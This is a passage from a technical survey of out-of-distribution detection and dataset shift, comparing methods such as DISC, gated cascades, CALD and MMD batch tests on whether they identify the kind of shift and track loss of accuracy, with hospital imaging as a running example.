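3. Compare the noisy image $x_\sigma$ with the denoised image $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ in several ways. The measures include squared pixel error, similarity of local structure, difference in the features of another network, stability of the internal representation under small changes, and differences in texture and frequency.
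4. Join all the results into one vector and pass it to a classifier or a clustering method.

With $M$ measures $d^{(1)},\dots,d^{(M)}$ and $N$ noise levels, the vector has $NM$ entries:

$$v(x)=\Big[\,d^{(m)}\big(x_{\sigma_i},D_{\sigma_i}(x_{\sigma_i})\big)\Big]_{m=1,\dots,M;\;i=1,\dots,N}$$

Structural similarity and the difference in network features complement each other. With a model trained on butterfly images, structural similarity separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones, while the difference in network features changed most for CIFAR images.

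With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the OOD families were three altered versions of CIFAR-10 (adversarially attacked, flipped left to right, and with a fifth of the pixels blacked out), butterflies, and handwritten digits. With ImageNet, they were difficult photographs of known classes (ImageNet-A), new classes (ImageNet-O), corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), CIFAR-10 images, and handwritten digits. The task was to name the family. In one version, Jaziri and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled examples. In the other, they clustered the images without labels and then matched the clusters to families.

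They ran the same tests on ten existing scores, both individually and combined into a vector. In the table, "named" is the percentage correct with labelled training examples, and "sorted" is the percentage correct with clustering. "Adjusted Mahalanobis" makes a small change to each image before scoring it.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 named | CIFAR-10 sorted | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet named | ImageNet sorted |
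|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.83 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 0.50 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 0.51 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 0.64 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Adjusted Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 52.9 | 48.6 | 0.65 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Existing scores joined | – | 70.8 | 49.1 | – | 33.7 | 23.4 |
| DISC | 0.83 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 0.74 | 62.0 | 47.8 |

The chance level depends on the number of families, which is uncertain. The main results list five for each experiment, but the appendix describes six for CIFAR-10 and reports detection results on eight for ImageNet. The ImageNet clustering must have used at least six, because several single scores reached only about 18 percent. Jaziri and colleagues matched clusters to families in the way that gave the most correct images, and with five of each, the best match is always at least 20 percent correct. If the families were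 equally large, chance was at most 17 percent on ImageNet, or 12.5 percent with eight families. On CIFAR-10 it was 20 percent or slightly less.

On CIFAR-10, each of the ten scores beat chance on its own, and the worst named the correct family 32 percent of the time. A single score therefore carries some information about the family, but far from enough to identify it. Combining the old scores raised accuracy by 18 points over the best of them. DISC added only another half a point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. An engineer who already computes several scores could thus get nearly all of the benefit on CIFAR-10 without a diffusion model, which has to denoise each image many times.

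The CIFAR-10 results also show that AUROC is a poor measure of this ability. Softmax and DISC detected OOD images equally well, but Softmax identified only 38 percent of the families, compared with 71 percent for DISC.

The single scores were poor detectors on ImageNet, which weakens the seemingly stronger case for DISC there. Energy's AUROC averaged 0.51, but ranged from 0.83 on handwritten digits to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 pictures, which it usually ranked as more familiar than real ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet's own difficult, new-class and corrupted photographs, it was between 0.52 and 0.59. A score that barely separates corrupted photographs from ordinary ones can't be used to identify the corruption either, so the low naming accuracy is weak evidence about whether a good detector's score would reveal the kind of shift. Jaziri and colleagues also shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by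 64 pixels, well below the usual size for the classifier they used, which may have weakened the scores computed from it.

DISC's own detection was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.99 on digits and 0.80 on CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 0.56 on corrupted photographs and 0.51 on flipped ones. Much of its 62 percent probably comes from families that look nothing like ImageNet.

Further tests on ImageNet suggest that the variety of measures matters more than the number of noise levels. The best of four measures, used alone at all ten levels, identified 50 percent of the families, while all four together at a single level identified 57 percent. The tables give results from 60.6 to 72.1 percent for the full method on what appears to be the same task, so smaller differences in these tests mean little.

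### Kinds without labelled examples

Labels made classification from the joined scores much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, clustering the joined scores was no more accurate than clustering the Mahalanobis distance alone, at 49 percent, but a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 71 percent. The joined scores did contain extra information, but the classifier needed examples of each family to learn which combinations of values mattered.

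A hospital can collect examples of some kinds of shift, such as films from other scanners, X-rays of the wrong body part and misfiled photographs, but it has no examples of a disease that hasn't appeared yet. A network trained to classify shifts into the kinds it has seen always picks one of them, so it might label films of a new disease as films from another scanner.

The DISC experiments don't test how the method handles a family missing from its training examples. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Lee and Kang found that scores fitted to one OOD dataset lost much or all of their advantage on other datasets. Clustering needs no labelled examples, but its groups are unnamed, so someone would have to inspect each one before the system could choose a treatment. About half of the images would also be in the wrong group.

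Identifying which dataset an image comes from is also easier than identifying the kind of shift. *COOkeD* (2025) notes that class and appearance usually change together in the OOD datasets furthest from the training data. A recogniser can therefore identify handwritten digits by their plain background without representing that digits are a new class. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses full-spectrum benchmarks, which come closer to testing the distinction a hospital needs. These benchmarks count known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, so a detector has to accept those images while rejecting new classes.

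### Gates and written definitions

Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of shift matter and build a separate test for each. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a phone app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments. Users also send it portraits, ordinary houses and monuments in other styles. Four tests check in turn whether an image is a natural colour photograph, whether it shows a building, whether the building is a monument, and whether the style is one of the four. The test that an image fails indicates its kind. Images that fail the last test go to experts, who may add a new style.

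Each gate was between 92 and 94 percent accurate on a test set of 6,354 images, but errors accumulate from gate to gate. The first three gates pass about 98, 98 and 92 percent of monuments in an unknown style. If the errors are independent, only about 88 percent of these monuments reach the gate that would send them to the experts, and the rest end up with the irrelevant images. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues report that the whole cascade separated the four known styles from everything else with 88 percent precision, compared with 41 percent for the app's original filter. However, it kept only 76 percent of the valid photographs, while the original filter kept 90 percent.

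The gates need a lot of prepared data. The second gate alone needs 50,000 images of buildings and 50,000 of other things. The gates also have no category for degraded photographs. The cascade tends to reject a badly blurred picture of a Gothic cathedral at the second or third gate as "not a building" or "not a monument", when the right treatment would be to ask for a sharper picture.

With a language model, written definitions can replace some of the labelled examples. *Detect, Classify, Act* (Mokhtar, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to factory inspection, where different defects call for different responses. Workers can trim a bent wire, but missing cables need a larger repair, and a new colour may just be a design change. A conventional detector first flags a product and outlines the suspicious area in red. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, then receives that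 image, a picture of a normal product and a written definition of each type of defect, and chooses the type.

The model chose correctly in 84.0 percent of cases, averaged over 14 products. Accuracy rose to 87.8 percent when perfect outlines replaced the detector's, and fell to 78.1 percent with a different detector. The detector's output therefore matters for naming defects as well as flagging them, because it shows the model where to look. Before testing, Mokhtar and colleagues corrected 36 wrong labels and merged several pairs of defect types that were too similar to distinguish.

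In *GenAU*, Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how well a model names defects it has not trained on. They trained an image-and-text model on one set of products and tested it on others, where some defect types were new. They gave the model a list of possible defects for each product. They measured naming by F1, which combines the share of named defects that are correct with the share of actual defects that the model names.

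| Test products | Detection, AUROC | Naming, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VisA, 14 defect types | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| MPDD, fewer defect types | 70.3% | 69.8% |

The model was better at detecting defects in VisA but much better at naming them in MPDD. This is partly because of the number of defect types, and partly because some VisA images contain several defects. Missing or misplaced parts were especially hard to locate because each patch of the image looks normal. The test also gave the model the names of the possible defects. A hospital could similarly define a known scanner fault for a model, but it could not define a disease that no one has described.

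Some methods explain why an input was flagged but leave a person to identify the kind of shift. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) compares an image with the features that usually accompany the predicted class. In one comparison, a clinical expert confirmed that an OOD image lacked those features, although the model had labelled it with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures how far an input is from altered versions of it that lie across the classifier's decision boundaries, and offers those versions as an explanation. The first method could show a radiologist that a film lacks the usual signs of pneumonia, but the radiologist would still have to decide whether the cause is a new disease or a poor image.

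### What an imperfect name is worth

Jaziri and colleagues argue that the kind of shift should determine whether a system denoises an image, discards it or retrains the model, but they measured only how often DISC identified the family of shift correctly. How useful that accuracy is depends on how much loss the mistakes cause. In the worked example with blurred images, a new class and a harmless change of style, abstaining on every image lost 0.31 on average, and knowing each image's kind of shift reduced the loss to 0.08. Suppose a recogniser identifies the kind correctly 71 percent of the time and divides its mistakes equally between the other two kinds. A system that acts on every label then loses 0.23. Also repairing the images labelled harmless reduces the loss to 0.21, because some of them are actually blurred. At 53 percent accuracy, acting on every label loses 0.32, which is worse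 than abstaining on every image.

Some mistakes also add much more to the loss than others. Mistaking a new class for a harmless change of style adds 0.9 on that image, while mistaking a harmless change for blur adds only 0.1. Two recognisers with the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

Even correctly identifying the kind of shift may not tell a system how to treat an input. Arora and colleagues recorded the classifier's accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset as well as the detection scores. A classifier trained on film reviews was 93.8 percent accurate on film reviews and 94.4 percent accurate on reviews of businesses. A classifier trained on SNLI was 90.1 percent accurate on SNLI but only 67.5 percent accurate on RTE. Both are background shifts, and perplexity detected both with an AUROC above 94 percent, but only the film-review classifier remained about as reliable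 on the unfamiliar data.

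## Experiments on whether the score tracks harm

A hospital deciding whether to accept a model's answers needs to know how much accuracy the model loses when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers have tested whether detectors' scores track this loss and whether unlabelled data is enough to estimate it.

### Three meanings of severity

The severity of a shift can mean how far the inputs lie from the training data, how large the disturbance is, or how much accuracy the model loses. Engineers set the size of a disturbance when they build a test, for example by choosing a blur radius. Distance depends on which features they compare and how. Loss of accuracy depends on the model, and measuring it requires labels. It is also only a proxy for harm, since a missed pneumonia may harm a patient more than a false alarm.

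In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues illustrate the difference by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measuring a network's accuracy at each step.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The images don't become OOD at any natural point along this scale. At factor 2, accuracy has dropped by 13 points, but the network still classifies about four in five images correctly. Single images don't follow the average either. In examples from Guérin and colleagues, the network recognises a cat even at factor 4 but mistakes a frog for a ship at the original brightness. To define the term unambiguously, they suggest calling a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. Under that definition, the same images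 can be OOD for one network and not for another, and the term no longer applies to a single image.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. To test the proxy, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and passes every ID image. They paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with a changed appearance and three with adversarial attacks. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

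When the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in at least half of the scenarios, because the networks also misclassified some ID images. It rejected no correct answers, since a network can't be right about a class it has no label for. When the OOD images came from changes in appearance or from attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

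These results follow from simple arithmetic. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, and the model's error rates are $e_{\text{ID}}$ and $e_{\text{OOD}}$, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\pi\,e_{\text{OOD}}}{\pi\,e_{\text{OOD}}+(1-\pi)\,e_{\text{ID}}}$$

If half the images were originals and half were at brightness factor 3, the detector would catch 88 percent of the errors, but 55 percent of the answers it rejected would be correct. The mix of inputs matters even more. If one image in a hundred showed a new class and the rest were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a perfect detector would catch only 14 percent of the errors. Most benchmarks contain a much larger share of OOD images, so the 7 percent figure probably understates the problem for a hospital that rarely sees a new disease.

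Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to catch OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on OOD images. They improved this monitor by fitting the boxes only to training images that the network classifies correctly, which for one network excluded just 127 of 50,000 images. Across all scenarios, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

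They advise grading monitors by the errors they catch. This is the right standard if the system can only accept or refuse an input, but it is too coarse for choosing what to do after a refusal, because a misread ordinary film and a film of an unseen disease both count as errors.

### Errors depend on the model

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, by Averly and Chao, likewise proposes rejecting an input exactly when the deployed model would misclassify it. They tested several classifiers on artistic renditions of known ImageNet classes, using a softmax threshold that accepts 95 percent of in-distribution images. CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text, are much more robust to such changes of style.

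| Classifier | Renditions classified correctly | Renditions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained by CLIP | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Large vision transformer trained by CLIP | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Accepting a rendition is usually the right treatment with the large transformer and usually the wrong one with the ordinary ResNet-50. The transformer's detector would still score worst on a benchmark that counts every accepted rendition as a failure.

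Across five detectors and a range of classifiers, the softmax probability was the best at separating right from wrong answers on ID images, and generally the best on images with a changed appearance. No detector was consistently best on images of new classes. Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the easier it is to pick out the answers it gets right. Part of this trend comes from their measure, the F1 score, because a detector that accepts everything would score 0.53 for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table and 0.93 for the large transformer. For errors on ID images, they used a measure without this flaw and found a similar trend, with some exceptions. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many other models, but its errors were harder to detect.

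Averly and Chao set the threshold so that 95 percent of the correctly classified in-distribution (ID) images pass, rather than 95 percent of all ID images. This threshold is stricter because misclassified images tend to score lower. With it, all five detectors wrongly accepted fewer images of new classes, and softmax improved the most. The change is easy to apply because it needs only labelled ID data.

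Researchers now often treat misread ordinary inputs and shifted inputs as one problem, failure detection. Jaeger and colleagues (2023) built the FD-Shifts benchmark for it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that simple baselines often remain competitive with newer scores on this benchmark. They applied the same protocol to 22 scores and grouped the OOD datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features.

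Scores based on class probabilities, including softmax, were the best at catching errors on ordinary images. For OOD images, the best score depended on the architecture and on how far the images were from the training data. With convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became stronger as distance grew. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly an input is reconstructed from the main directions of the training features. A deployed system can't choose its detector by distance, because the distance of the next shift isn't known in advance.

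Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict which detectors would work well from the trained network alone, using eight measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. They fitted a predictor to one convolutional architecture and used it to shortlist about eight scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, closing 55 to 80 percent of the gap. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. An engineer still has to test detectors on the model that the detectors will monitor. Softmax is a sensible starting point if the aim is to catch errors.

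### The same scanner change in different tasks

Harm also depends on what the model predicts. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to predict four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer persisting or returning at its original site (local), in nearby lymph nodes (regional) or elsewhere in the body (distant). They split the scans by one scanner setting at a time. For each outcome, they trained a model on scans with the more common setting and tested it on 100 patients with that setting and 100 with the other.

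The table shows the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar settings, measured by the concordance index. This index is roughly the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients by risk, so 0.5 is chance.

| Outcome | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| Local | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.137 |
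| Regional | 0.027 | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.053 |
| Distant | 0.032 | 0.299 | 0.046 | 0.112 |

Increasing slice thickness from 2 to 2.5 millimetres barely changed predictions of overall survival, but lowered the performance of the model predicting regional failure from 0.741 to 0.577. An out-of-distribution score computed from the scan alone would be the same for both predictions. The exact drops are uncertain because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional failure, so a test group of 100 would contain about six.

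Detectors designed for classifiers did badly here. The energy score's average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.45, below chance for all four outcomes. Zhao and colleagues explain that the logits of a survival model describe risk over time rather than confidence in a class. Unfamiliar scans tended to get higher predicted risk and therefore larger logits, which count as a sign of familiarity in the energy score.

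Their own score, HazardDev, adds up the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average training patient's risk over all time intervals. It reached average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.59. Because the training average is the same for everyone, the score ranks patients by total predicted risk. A hospital that rejected the inputs with the highest scores would withhold predictions for the patients the model considers most ill, whether or not their scans were unfamiliar.

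Across the 16 combinations of outcome and setting, the correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the drop in performance was 0.258, and the rank correlation was 0.050. Zhao and colleagues conclude that how easily a detector separates a shift is a poor guide to how much harm the shift does. Sixteen points are weak support for this, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive. HazardDev also detected none of the shifts well. The differences between outcomes in the table are better evidence that detectability doesn't always track harm.

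### Making a model contradict itself

Disagreement methods are meant to track harm more closely. They rely on the observation that separately trained models often agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on out-of-distribution ones. Detectron, for example, trains a small ensemble to disagree, within limits, with the deployed model on a new batch, and bases its decision on how often the ensemble succeeds.

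Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt this idea to prior-fitted networks. These are models for tabular data that take a labelled training set and new rows together and predict the new labels in one pass, without retraining. The method, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), has five steps:

1. Set aside some labelled ID examples, called anchors.
2. Record the model's predictions on an unlabelled batch.
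3. Adjust the model's final layers in 50 small steps that reward correct answers on the anchors and answers on the batch that contradict the recorded predictions.
4. Measure the loss on the anchors.
5. Compare it with the losses from 50 batches known to be ID, and raise an alarm if it is among the lowest 5 percent.

A low loss signals a shift because of how the two goals in step 3 interact. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss, $g_d$ the gradient of the loss that rewards disagreement, and $\eta$ the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

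$$-\eta\,\|g_a\|^2-\eta\,\langle g_a,g_d\rangle$$

If the batch resembles the anchors, contradicting the predictions on the batch also makes the answers on the anchors worse, so the inner product is negative and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in feature space, the model can contradict its predictions there and still improve on the anchors. None of these steps measures accuracy on the batch, so only experiments can show whether the alarm tracks harm.

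Nguyen and colleagues tested two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. Seven were tables, such as hospital and census records, and seven were images or texts that other networks had converted into features. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. They then compared CALD with 15 other detectors. The table shows average results for six methods, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5 percent of ID batches.

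| Method | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Softmax | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| D-MMD, a test for any change in distribution | 94% | 17% |

Methods that measure distance or any change in distribution flagged nearly everything. CALD with TabICL was much more selective, but its advantage over softmax was modest. It detected equally well and raised no alarm 12 points more often. Nguyen and colleagues mostly describe the better of the two CALD versions on each dataset, which makes the method look stronger than either version alone. They also chose the step size for each dataset partly from known OOD data, which a hospital would not have.

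Some of the false alarms are debatable. CALD flagged almost every batch of a bank's sales calls made after the financial crash of September 2008, when accuracy was 4.4 points lower. That drop counts as benign because it is below the 4.8-point limit, but the limit comes from a statistical bound for samples of 1,280, not from the harm the errors do. CALD also flagged almost every batch of planned hospital admissions, which was clearly a false alarm because a model trained on emergency admissions was 2.3 points more accurate on the planned ones.

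Even a correct alarm doesn't determine how a system should treat the input. Nguyen and colleagues tried a variant of TabPFN designed to withstand drift, but every harmful shift remained harmful, and the variant did worse on three of the datasets.

### Why alarms and accuracy come apart

An identity that Nguyen and colleagues prove explains the false alarms. Let $w(x,y)$ be how many times more common an example is after the shift than before. If the shift introduces no examples that were impossible before, the loss of accuracy is

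$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(w(x,y)-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong on }x\}\big]$$

Equally large changes in distribution can raise or lower a model's error rate, because only the examples it gets wrong count toward that rate. Suppose 20 percent of a hospital's films come from portable machines, and the model misreads 40 percent of those and 2.5 percent of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10 percent. If the portable share doubles, the error rate rises to 17.5 percent. If the hospital retires the portable machines, it falls to 2.5 percent. The two changes are the same size because each shifts a fifth of the films from one group to the other.

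CALD responds to changes anywhere in feature space, including where the model is right. With TabPFN, the shift to planned admissions lowered the anchor loss by 0.352, even though accuracy rose. A shift between hospitals in tissue images lowered it by only 0.069, even though accuracy fell by 8.9 points. The alarm tracked harm when a single kind of shift became gradually stronger. As Nguyen and colleagues increased the share of bird photographs that break the usual link between species and background, AUROC rose steadily with the loss of accuracy.

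They then created prevalence shifts by changing the class proportions, and concept shifts by swapping the labels of a batch without changing its inputs. The table gives the AUROC on four of ten datasets.

| Dataset | No shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 91 points |
| Credit default | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 67 points |
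| Bank calls | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Forest cover | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, AUROC under concept shift stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, because the inputs hadn't changed. Forest cover was the exception because the sampling had slightly altered the inputs. CALD detected the prevalence shifts on seven datasets, although these shifts hardly changed accuracy. A hospital relying on CALD would have investigated them but missed the far more harmful concept shifts.

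The theory behind CALD gives one useful guarantee and one narrow one. If engineers fix all settings in advance, at most 7 percent of ID batches raise a false alarm, and the measured rate was about 6.5 percent. The narrow guarantee concerns detection. After $T$ steps, the expected anchor loss for an ID batch exceeds that for a shifted batch by at least

$$T\eta\,(\gamma-\epsilon B)$$

minus a term that is small when $T\eta$ is small. Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on ID batches, $\epsilon$ how much the shifted features still resemble the anchors' features, and $B$ is a constant. The bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $\gamma/B$, which means an extreme shift. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten datasets, and the condition failed on all of them. The conflict itself was stronger for ID batches on nine of the ten, so the proposed mechanism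 is probably right even though the theorem covers none of these cases.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating the accuracy itself is more direct. Nguyen and colleagues measure the drop in confidence, which is the model's average probability for the true label on ID examples minus its average top probability on the new batch. They propose raising an alarm only when both CALD and the confidence drop indicate a problem. The next results use TabPFN with one fixed step size and include the tissue samples twice, once for each of the two networks that processed the images.

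| Signal | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence drop | 97% | 76% |
| Both together | 77% | 83% |

Adding the confidence drop to CALD removed many false alarms with little downside. The confidence drop alone, which needs no fine-tuning, detected far more harmful shifts than the combination and avoided false alarms on benign shifts nearly as often. However, it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, and it raised an alarm on every batch of bank calls, where confidence fell sharply but accuracy did not.

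Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the confidence drop approximates the loss of accuracy. The model's confidence must match its accuracy on ID data. The batch must be a mix of ID inputs and inputs so distant that the model gives them all the same prediction. The model's confidence in that prediction must also match how often the prediction is right, which nobody can check without labels from the new batch.

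Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold $t$ on labelled ID data so that the share of inputs above $t$ equals the model's accuracy. The estimated accuracy on a new batch is the share of its inputs above $t$. If a model is right on 95 percent of ordinary films and 88 percent of films from a new scanner exceed the threshold, the estimate for the new scanner is 88 percent. This is correct if the share of films above $t$ still equals the model's accuracy. But if a tenth of the films show an unseen disease, the rest are ordinary, and the model labels the diseased films pneumonia as confidently as it labels ordinary ones, the estimate stays at 95 percent while accuracy falls to 85.5 percent.

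Under covariate shift, engineers can also use the identity for $\Delta$. If the labelling rule hasn't changed and every kind of film in the new batch also occurs in the ID data, $w$ depends only on the film, and engineers can estimate it from unlabelled films. The hospital with portable machines could predict the rise to 17.5 percent errors from the new share of portable films and its existing error rates. When older labelled data shows where the model makes mistakes, a label-free statistic can detect a shift towards them, so Nguyen and colleagues' claim that no such statistic can do this is too strong. The prediction fails if the batch contains a new disease or the definition of pneumonia has changed.

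All these estimates rely on an assumption about the shift instead of new labels, and no one can confirm that assumption from the unlabelled batch. Labelling a random sample avoids the problem. If a radiologist labels 200 films from the new batch and the model is right on about 90 percent of them, the hospital knows the accuracy on that batch to within about 4 points, whatever kind of shift occurred.

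## Tests on batches of inputs

When the accuracy of a hospital's model falls to 90 percent, the right fix depends on the cause. If pneumonia has become more common, the hospital can recalibrate the model's outputs. If the images come from a new scanner, it can harmonise them. Statistical tests on a batch of unlabelled X-rays can often distinguish these two shifts, but they don't identify other causes.

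### Why many films show what one cannot

No single film in the January intake is unusual, so a change in class proportions can be detected only across a batch. If 5 percent of patients have pneumonia, a batch of 100 films contains 5 cases on average, and fewer than one batch in a thousand would contain 15 or more by chance.

The hospital doesn't know which new films show pneumonia, but it has the model's answers. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained when 0.1 percent of patients had pneumonia. In January it marks 5 percent of patients as positive. Because the model makes errors, 5 percent is not necessarily the new prevalence. But if each class looks the same as before, the model's error rates within each class are also unchanged, so

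$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

Let $p$ be the old distribution, $q$ the new one, $y$ the true label, and $\hat y$ the predicted label. Engineers measure $p(\hat y\mid y)$ on old labelled data, count the new predictions to get $q(\hat y)$, and solve for the new class proportions $q(y)$.

Suppose a model marks 80 percent of pneumonia films and 3 percent of other films as pneumonia. At 5 percent prevalence, it marks 6.85 percent of all films. If that share rises to 14.55 percent in January, the estimated prevalence is $(0.1455-0.03)/(0.80-0.03)=0.15$. This estimate could be off by about 9 percentage points with 100 films and about 4 with 500. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to estimate the share of OOD inputs.

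Lipton and colleagues show that the model can be biased or inaccurate, provided its pattern of predictions differs enough from class to class. If it can't distinguish two diseases at all, its outputs can't be used to tell which of them has become more common. Every class in the new batch must also have occurred in the training data.

### Comparing outputs and comparing features

Lipton and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test, black box shift detection, which checks whether the distribution of a model's outputs has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses a version based on the softmax probabilities. For each class, it finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. If 90 percent of old films but 78 percent of new ones have a pneumonia probability below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.12. With $C$ classes there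 are $C$ tests, so each must reach a significance level of $0.05/C$ to keep the overall false alarm rate at about 5 percent.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the images themselves, after a network has converted each one into a feature vector $z$. A kernel $\kappa$ gives two vectors a similarity near 1 if they are close and near 0 if they are far apart. For $m$ old images and $n$ new ones, the statistic is

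$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z_i,z_j)}_{\text{old with old}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z'_i,z'_j)}_{\text{new with new}}-\underbrace{\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(z_i,z'_j)}_{\text{old with new}}$$

If old and new images have an average similarity of 0.60 within each group and 0.55 across groups, the statistic is $0.60+0.60-1.10=0.10$. To judge whether 0.10 is large, engineers pool the images, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as high.

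Rabanser and colleagues tried both approaches on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts, including noise, rotations, adversarial attacks and the removal of images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

| Images in the new batch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output test, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network, all shifts | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
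| Output test, one class made rarer | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Detection was also harder when a shift affected only part of the batch. With 1,000 images, the output test detected 84 percent of shifts that altered every image, but 54 percent of those that altered one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit the second case better.

### From a detected shift to its kind

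*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines the two tests to identify the kind of shift. The procedure needs labels for a reference set from before deployment, but not for the new batch.

1. Run the output test and MMD. Together they give $C+1$ results, and a shift counts as detected if any of them is significant at $0.05/(C+1)$.
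2. If there is a shift, estimate the new class proportions from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that its class proportions match the estimate.
4. Compare the features of the new batch with those of the resampled reference set. If no significant difference remains, conclude that only prevalence has shifted.
5. If a difference remains, conclude that there is a covariate shift, and compare the outputs as well. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that prevalence has shifted too.

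For step 2, Roschewitz and colleagues use an estimator that looks for a weight $w_i=q(i)/p(i)$ for each class $i$. The right weights satisfy

$$\frac1m\sum_{x}\frac{p(i\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(j\mid x)}\approx p(i)$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ new images. The denominator counts films from classes that have become more common for less, and films from rarer classes for more. With the right weights, the new batch therefore has the old class proportions again.

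Prevalence shift changes the class proportions but not the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$. A reference set resampled to the new proportions $q(y)$ therefore has the same distribution as the new batch, $\sum_y q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that any fixed function of the input also keeps its distribution within each class. The features and outputs should match too, apart from sampling and estimation error, so a clear remaining difference means that something besides the proportions has changed.

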